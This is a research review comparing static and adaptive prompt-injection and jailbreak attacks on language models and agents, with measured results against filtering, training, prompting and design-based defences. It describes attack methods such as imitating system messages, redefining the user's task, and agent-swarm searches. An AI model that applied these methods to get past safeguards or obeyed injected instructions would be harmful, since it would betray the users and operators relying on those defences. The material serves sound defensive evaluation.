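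Zhan and colleagues used two small models and 100 test cases, and they had full access to their targets, which few attackers outside a laboratory have. Their attack was weaker on longer tasks because it steered only the agent's first step. A larger study later that year relaxed some of these conditions.

### Twelve defences and four methods of attack

Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked defences of four families:

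- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add text that tells the model what to attend to.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model's weights using examples of attacks.
- Filtering defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

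One of the lead authors, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped to design StruQ.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. RPO was the only defence they attacked with a gradient search. In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model revised its input over five rounds, and the researchers then adjusted the model's weights to favour inputs that had scored well. They also gave the model the section of each defence's paper that described how the defence worked. In their evolutionary search, one language model wrote variants of candidate injections kept in a pool, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The fourth method was a public competition between people.

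Most of the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences. For example, the success rate rose from about 1% to over 95% against Spotlighting and from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign.

Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks and meets injected instructions. The table below covers seven of them and omits MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The static attack used one fixed template. The search used up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios, and a scenario counted as broken if any query succeeded.

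| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
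| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

The static template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing any defence on that model with that template would have given 0% whether or not the defence worked. Spotlighting's 1% has a similar explanation, because it was measured on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B already trained against injections. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

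The table also shows that the headline rates depend on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 47% of scenarios protected by Spotlighting, compared with 75% of unprotected ones, so the defence may have helped there. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

### Why each family failed

Spotlighting marks trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Both rely on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task, but many successful injections presented the malicious action as a step that the task required. Focusing the model on the task gives it no reason to reject such an injection. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack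 that worked with prompting defences and those that worked without them. The reinforcement-learning method's attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time.

The defences that relied on training had learned to resist particular examples. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 100% of the time against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and it got past the training defences mostly by imitating the system-level messages that developers use to instruct a model. Nasr and colleagues conclude, as research on images did, that training gives real resistance only when developers search for new attacks as they train.

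The filters in the study are mostly small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, with no visible attempt to override instructions, so a filter could catch them only by also flagging many real notes. PIGuard performed best, with an attack success rate of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's advantage may come from blocking more text in general.

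Data Sentinel checks text by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to produce the key, it is probably following instructions in the text. The successful attacks did not interfere with this check. They redefined the user's task, so that the model did the attacker's task under the original name. The model's accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80%, about the same as with no defence. Data Sentinel used a form of min-max training, but its search evidently missed attacks of this kind.

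MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If an action appears in both runs, MELON treats the tool results as containing an instruction, since the summary request didn't ask for that action. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about this design, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. When the attacker knew the design, the search quickly found injections that behaved differently depending on the task, and the success rate rose by 19 percentage points to 95%.

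### The human competition

More than 500 people entered the competition, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. The organisers offered $20,000 in prizes and didn't tell competitors that some of the agents had defences. Competitors wrote one injection at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Shorter successful entries scored more, and the shortest on each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

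Most attempts failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. Competitors still found 69 successful injections against MELON in all, which a provider looking only at the average would miss. The averages also measure the defences poorly because different people attempted different challenges. On one challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who took part.

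Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, and the competitors together broke all 29. The comparison favours the competitors because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result supports using people as well as programs to test a defence, but it's weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats a program. Automated attackers have also become much stronger since 2025.

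### How far the results carry

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget, but real attackers could probably afford the attacks on the agent defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The feedback the attackers received is a better reason for caution. The search used against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually doesn't see how a stranger's agent responds to it, and would have to practise on a copy of the system. That is easy if the defence is public or on sale, and harder if a company built it for its own use.

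Some of the increase from the static rate to the adaptive rate may come from having more attempts rather than from adaptation. The static attack used a fixed template, while the search could try up to 800 different injections in each scenario. The paraphrasing experiment by Zhan and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of adaptation, because both of its attacks used optimised strings.

The researchers usually examined defences one at a time, but companies often combine several. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got through combinations. One of the defences, MetaSecAlign, is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing tests of other defences on the two models gives a rough check. With PIGuard in front, the search broke 61% of scenarios on the ordinary Llama and 64% on MetaSecAlign, but the median number of queries rose from 45 to 93. With MELON, the success rate fell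 from 95% to 84% and the median rose from 13 queries to 77. In these tests, adding a second defence made attacks take more queries but did little to prevent them. The extra queries could still matter to a provider that watches for repeated attempts.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are not comparable across all twelve defences, because they used each original paper's own test. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a chosen phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to get a harmful answer. Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, so the study provides more evidence about prompt injection. It did not test anything like the paired classifiers that Anthropic runs around its models.

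Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results are evidence against the stronger claim, encouraged by the low attack success rates in the original papers, that the defences would also stop someone who studied them.

### Defences that limit what injected text can do

All twelve defences depend on a model to either ignore or recognise an injected instruction. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that some injections will fool a model and limits what can happen when they do. Five of its ten authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the study of the twelve defences.

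*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains the design. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

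Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in some meeting notes and send the client a report. The agent fixes this two-step plan before anything reads the notes. If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to delete files, the model that reads it cannot delete anything. The hidden text could still supply a false address, so the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and the policy can block sending a confidential report there.

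This protection doesn't depend on the wording of the injection, so rewording it thousands of times doesn't help the attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the right action depends on what the untrusted text contains.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) summarise CaMeL's trade-offs in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kinds it covers succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, and developers have to rewrite an existing agent to adopt it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some of the fragment's features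 make it difficult to give strong guarantees about how information flows.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover injections that make a summary misleading, because no tool is involved. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels that leak private information indirectly. In one, the attacker triggers an error and learns something from the fact that it occurred. Many useful tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads, such as adding any meeting mentioned in an email to a calendar. CaMeL then asks the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

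CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted and builds its plan from it, so it can't stop a jailbreak. A program can check whether an agent is about to email an unapproved address, but there is no comparably simple rule for deciding whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon.

### Defences tested against adaptive attackers in 2026

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested these designs on static benchmarks too. They ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks each action an agent attempts against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates the list, so the attack disguised the malicious action as routine to get the model to permit it. Injections succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% with Progent under the standard attack and 2.6% under the adaptive one. The share of ordinary tasks completed under attack fell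 from 45% to about 26%.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The agent was a small model, the researchers tried only one handwritten attack, and they suspect that the disguise made the agent less likely to follow the injection. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle. An attacker who used only actions that the permissions already allow might do better, but the researchers leave that test for future work.

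In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks against it. This kind of check suits the task because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear.

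*RAISED* (2026) presents a training method against prompt injection and claims robustness only to static attacks. The paper also reports an automated adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never scored above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this failed search as evidence of robustness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on a different model, Qwen3-4B, and again found that good results against static attacks could disappear once the attacker optimised against the defence.

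Developers have also begun to search for new attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did with images. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI then used the attacker to harden GPT-5.6, and calls the result highly robust to prompt injection. The attacker had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations, so the method's benefits in those areas are less certain.

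The strongest recent test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack. The agents split into teams, tried different strategies, and shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, with a total budget of 320 queries. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target model carry out an action unrelated to the user's request. Three leading open models each resisted in only one scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 66, or in 87 counting only the first 150 queries.

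So a recent model can resist a strong adaptive attacker much of the time, which the models in the 2025 study mostly could not. The actions in the main test were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them than obviously damaging ones, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. They left those defences on in a smaller test of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, where a version of the attack succeeded in 6 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the weaker models in the main test. That attack was limited to 25 queries and used a different attacking model, so the low number can't be credited to the outside defences alone.

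The result also depended on which model attacked. In the main comparison, Kurakin and colleagues first used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, and none of them broke Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. When Argon was the attacker, it broke 13 of the same scenarios with the same number of queries.

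## Experiments that compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model

Researchers who retest a published defence usually compare their attack success rate with the one its designers measured. The two tests may differ in the model, tasks and number of attempts as well as the attack. A cleaner experiment keeps the model and the attacker's goals the same and changes only the method of attack.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early experiment of this kind, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI systems, ran in January 2025. CAISI staff used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting the benchmark's own attacks. With red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's simulated office tasks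 and then tried them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and workplace-chat environments.

Holding tasks back rules out attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them. AgentDojo also counts only one attempt per task, so extra attempts don't explain the increase. The main difference was that people had studied this particular model.

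In a separate test, CAISI repeated its attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Since the rate was still well below 100%, some tasks must have been much harder to attack successfully than others.

### Four methods of attack on three Claude models

A much larger comparison covers three recent models from Anthropic. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, collected 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, which range from child abuse and cybercrime to copyright infringement and bad medical advice. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, released results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. The attacks had access only to the text the models returned, and they came from four families:

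- Static disguises apply six fixed changes to each request, such as encoding it, splitting it into pieces or presenting it as an encyclopaedia article.
- In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority or posing a hypothetical. It gets no feedback from the target.
- In iterative refinement, the attacking model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the prompt, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams.
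- In tree search, the attacking model writes several prompts and a scorer rates the target's replies. The search then develops the promising prompts and drops the others, for up to three levels.

Five judge models from five companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
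| Static disguises (share of prompts) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion (share of goals) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Iterative refinement (share of goals, incomplete runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Tree search (share of goals) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

On Opus 4.8, tree search has a success rate 50 times that of the disguises, but the two rates define an attempt differently. For the disguises, an attempt is one prompt, and each goal had six prompts. For tree search, an attempt is a whole search, which can produce about two dozen prompts. The disguises got 80 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. If each answer belonged to a different goal, the disguises succeeded on 1.0% of goals on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, which are the highest rates possible. Tree search's success rate per goal was therefore at least 8 times as high on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times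 as high on Fable 5.

Feedback explains only part of this remaining gap. On both Fable models, just over half of the successful searches worked at the first level, before the attacking model had any reply to learn from. This share is approximate because the totals in this breakdown differ somewhat from the confirmed totals. Much of the advantage seems to come from having a model write a plausible new reason for each request. A request framed as security training or academic research may look legitimate, while an encoded request is still plainly harmful once the target decodes it.

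Franco concludes that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models, but the evidence covers only six well-known disguises on two models from one company. FAR.AI also used fixed techniques for its leaderboard, but in new combinations, and rated some other leading models as easy to break.

### Persuasion without feedback

In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model writes a new prompt for each goal, so the attack is not a mechanical disguise. It is not adaptive either, because the target's responses don't affect the prompts. A tester could write them all in advance, as in any static test.

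Persuasion did much worse than tree search on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but came within about one percentage point of it on Fable 5.1. A fixed test made of persuasive prompts would therefore have revealed most of the weakness that tree search found in Fable 5.1. So a fixed test can be informative if its attacks happen to suit the model's weaknesses, but the tester may not know beforehand which attacks will.

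The models' weaknesses also differed by subject. With persuasion and tree-search attacks pooled, 45.6% of attempts at psychological manipulation goals succeeded against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on writing software exploits (21.9%), where success rates against both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation (21.7%), although it was the most robust of the three overall.

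### The newest model was the least robust

Only the persuasion and tree search attacks ran in full on all three models. Across both methods, attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was therefore less robust to these two methods overall than either earlier model. On child-safety goals, however, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

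The main caveat is that Franco changed the attacking model between the two rounds. An open model with 32 billion parameters attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one with 27 billion parameters attacked Fable 5.1. Both attackers were versions of Alibaba's Qwen altered to remove refusals. If the newer attacker is better, Fable 5.1 will look weaker than it is. The effect could be large, as it was in the Google DeepMind study of agent swarms.

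Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the difference between the attackers fully explains the results. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. Fable 5.1 looked safer than Fable 5 on child-safety goals, which a stronger attacker should not have caused. And a stronger attacker should help all methods about equally, but from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 the success rate rose 18-fold for persuasion and only 1.7-fold for tree search.

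The last argument is the weakest. Persuasion involves a single attempt, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes. Tree search can make up for a poor first draft by trying more, so a model that writes better might help it less. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size.

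Franco also changed the scorer that guides tree search. For Fable 5.1, the attacking model scored its own results, and the panel upheld 94% of the successes it flagged, compared with 60% in the tree search on Fable 5. The new scorer may therefore have been stricter and missed more real successes, which would make the rate for Fable 5.1 too low. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 has neither problem.

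### Refusal rate against robustness

An empty reply can't be harmful, so the attack success rate is the product of two quantities:

success rate = (share of attempts answered) × (share of answers that are harmful).

Franco reports each method's success rate for all attempts and for answered attempts only. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of attempts that were answered.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
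|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: attempts answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: answers that were harmful | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: attempts answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: answers that were harmful | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 mainly because it answered less often. When unanswered attempts were excluded, the two models gave harmful answers about equally often, and Fable 5.1 was still somewhat worse than both. Under persuasion, excluding unanswered attempts made little difference, and Fable 5.1's attack success rate was still almost 14 times Fable 5's.

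Fable 5's protection under tree search is still real. An attacker who gets no answer gets no help, so the rate for all attempts is the better measure of what the attacks achieved. The rate for answered attempts helps show where the protection comes from and what might happen if an attacker found a way to get replies more often. Silence is also a drawback if the model ignores harmless requests too, but the study couldn't measure this because it included none.

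The adjusted rates don't compare the models perfectly fairly either, since each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 ignored the blatant requests and answered only the well-disguised ones, the prompts it answered would be harder to handle than those Opus 4.8 answered, and an equal rate of harmful answers would hide Fable 5's better judgement. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to answer, although a filter around the model could also cause one.

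### Isolating the effect of feedback

Tree search differs from a static disguise in its wording, its number of tries and its use of feedback. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested the effect of feedback separately. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job and an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the model recommends whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the reply to the paper's reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five contests for every pairing in every scenario.

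The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. Each model faced 315 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded in none of the contests against Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and in three (1.0%) against Gemini. By round 15, the success rates had reached 7.9% against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, which the later version of the paper revised.

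Part of this increase comes from having 15 chances instead of one. The researchers had also adjusted the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, so a low first-round rate is less surprising. To measure the effect of feedback, they gave two groups of attackers the same number of attempts (15) on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could see neither won none of 36.

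This experiment is the most direct evidence in these studies that adapting matters, because both groups had the same number of attempts, but it was small. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, and two wins were doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The attackers without a history also couldn't see their own past prompts, so they may have kept repeating themselves. A third group that saw its past prompts but not the replies would have shown whether attackers benefited from learning from the replies or just from varying their prompts.

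Jain and colleagues also varied the defender's memory. With Opus 4.6 attacking, 57% of attacks succeeded when the defender had no memory of failed attempts and 31% when it had the whole conversation in memory. When they also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 15%. A chatbot user can gain the advantage of attacking a defender with no memory by opening a new chat after each refusal.

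### What happens when an adaptive attack becomes a fixed one

Testers can reuse attacks that were found adaptively as a static test for the next model. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of prompts unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had broken, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. A new model could therefore do well on a list of attacks that broke an older one without being any harder to break with attacks developed against it.

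Attacks transferred unevenly between models. Sequences that had broken GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had broken Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar pattern for attacks by people, which tended to transfer from more robust models to weaker ones but not the reverse. Sequences that had broken Opus 4.6 were an exception, working on Gemini in only 3 of 36 trials.

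The results also depended on the attacker. In total across defenders, Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. This threefold difference between attackers on identical targets is another reason for caution about Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

Models with similar averages had opposite weaknesses. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, attackers got a previous user's password from Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted a paper because of forged review scores in 26 of 60, compared with none for Opus 4.6 and one for GPT-5.4. The researchers then added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none across two scenarios involving false claims of authority, but stayed at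 18 in 45 in the password scenario.

### Whether an easier set of cases explains the gap

Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so researchers sometimes run them on fewer cases than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* does this in its test of seven defences on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate of any static attack against each defence, averaged across the defences, was 21.7%. For adaptive attacks, the equivalent average was 41.8%, which is 20.1 percentage points higher.

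The static attacks covered 420 AgentDojo cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40. The researchers chose those 40 from cases in which a simple static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. They report no static success rate for the 40 cases alone, so the choice of easier cases could account for part of the gap between static and adaptive success rates.

The undefended model gives a rough check, because it has no defence for an attacker to adapt to. Its highest success rate still rose from 46.2% under static attacks to 57.5% under adaptive ones, so either the easier cases or generally stronger attacks must explain the increase. If the same causes raised the defended models' rates by the same 11.3 points, they account for a little over half of the 20-point gap. If they raised those rates by the same proportion instead, about a quarter, they account for only 5 points.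 That leaves a gap of roughly 9 to 15 points.

Comparing defences on the same cases avoids most of the problem. The table gives the average success rate over five static attacks and six adaptive ones.

| Defence | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
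| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

PIGuard appears to stop nine tenths of otherwise successful attacks in the static column, but it stops none in the adaptive column. The easier cases can't readily explain this difference, because the undefended model faced the same 40 cases. If anything, choosing cases on which the undefended model had failed should make the defences look better by comparison.

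Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching gave about the same protection in both columns. Static tests overstated the protection from the two filters, PromptGuard and PIGuard, the most. MetaSecAlign lost some of its advantage but still stopped about three fifths of the adaptive attacks.

Each attack was tested on only 40 cases, so one more success raises its success rate by 2.5 points, and small differences mean little. The gap between the highest static and highest adaptive rates was also smaller on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 points. The researchers' defence trains the model to check each action against the user's request, and on Qwen3-4B it kept the average adaptive rate to 2.9%. This result is promising, but the researchers who designed the defence also ran the attacks.

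### How judges change the success rate

A static test usually judges each answer after the attack is over. In an adaptive attack, the judge also guides the search and often decides when to stop it, so its mistakes have more effect. If the judge wrongly reports a success, the false success is counted and the search ends before it can find a real one. The error can therefore raise the reported success rate and lower the true one.

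The distortion was large for Franco's iterative refinement on Opus 4.8, where the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the first scorer had flagged. This implies that the success rate would have been about 49% with the first scorer alone, instead of 7.7%.

A panel of judges reduces this problem, but researchers still have to choose how many judges must call an answer harmful for the attack to count as a success. The next table shows how that choice, on a five-judge panel, affects the success rate for persuasion and tree search combined.

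| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 2 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

For Opus 4.8, the strictest and loosest rules give results that differ by a factor of more than seven on the same answers. Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule, but the ranking of the other two depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 when the threshold is one or two votes.

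Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges called between 58% and 67% harmful, so a four-out-of-five rule often requires all four of the others to agree. The panel saw only answers that the first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false successes but couldn't recover successes that the scorer had missed.

In a small manual sample of answers from Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing but then gave the requested content. A judge that read only the opening would miss these, and Franco reasonably counts them as jailbreaks. Even careful readers may disagree about some of them, though. One answer listed tactics of emotional manipulation as things to recognise, and a list like that could help a victim as well as an abuser.

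Replacing the judge with ordinary software does not remove the problem. Jain and colleagues used programmed checks, such as whether a protected password appeared in the output. Their main rules found 108 successes in 945 contests, and a broader search of the same outputs found 152. The broader search raised the count for Opus 4.6 from 25 to 48 and for GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, which reversed their order. One of the original checks could miss a leaked email address because the address contained a word that the program treated as a sign of refusal. The broader search also made mistakes, because some of the extra successes it counted only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

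A judge that labels an answer harmful may not check whether it is correct. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude models' scores on five ability tests. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on factual recall tasks. A confirmed jailbreak is therefore more likely to yield a useful answer from a strong model than from a weak one, and developers can't count on the jailbreak to degrade the answer.

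### From automated attackers to motivated people

These experiments can isolate the effect of a particular attacking program on a particular model within a fixed budget. They are useful for comparing defences or model versions under equally strong attacks. However, a person determined to get a harmful answer may use other methods or exceed that budget.

Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model's training can make it refuse to write some attacks, which leaves out strategies that a human might use. Franco avoided this by using attackers with their refusals removed, but those were mid-sized open models, weaker than the systems they attacked. Both studies also ended each attack after a set number of steps. In Franco's tree search, later steps added fewer successes than the first, which suggests that the program was running out of new approaches. A person at that point might try an attack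 that the program would not produce.

People can also judge whether an answer is good enough to use. Someone who gets a partial answer can ask follow-up questions, split the work into harmless-looking parts or take the rest to another model. An experiment that scores one answer to one request would miss most of this.

However, an adaptive success rate may overestimate how often casual misusers would succeed, since they would try fewer prompts than a program that sends dozens for each of thousands of goals. Only the experiment by CAISI and its British partners had people develop the attacks, and it produced the largest increase in success rate of the experiments here, from 11% to 81%. But it tested a 2024 model, and its attackers were professional red-teamers.

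## Human attackers in competitions, bounties and audits

Developers and testing organisations also pay people to attack live models, since people may try attacks that a program would not produce. In a competition, many people attack the same models for prizes. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report working attacks. In an audit, a small expert team examines a system in depth. Organisers report results as breaks per attempt, hours or dollars, and these numbers are easy to misread.

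### A month of attacks on 22 models

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to attack AI agents built on 22 models from eight companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 policy violations. They got every model to show all the forbidden behaviours the organisers had set as targets.

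The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of a successful attack. In one, a shopping assistant's instructions stated that the user was 14 years old, and competitors had to make it buy a gun anyway. Competitors didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge assessed each attempt straight away, so competitors could quickly revise failed attacks. Human experts decided appeals.

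Dividing the violations by the attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper's own average is 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Attacks that competitors typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent read. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Competitors chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that prompt injection was the more serious weakness.

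The organisers then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks also worked for many different harmful tasks. One template, which an attacker could reuse without skill by swapping in a new task, produced violations for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

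The organisers selected 4,700 of the competition's successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Models violated their rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most did so for nearly 100% with ten. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition. This test was static, but it was much harder than a typical static test because people had developed the attacks against live models. It may become easier as models change. In the later experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks replayed on a different model worked in only 12% of trials.

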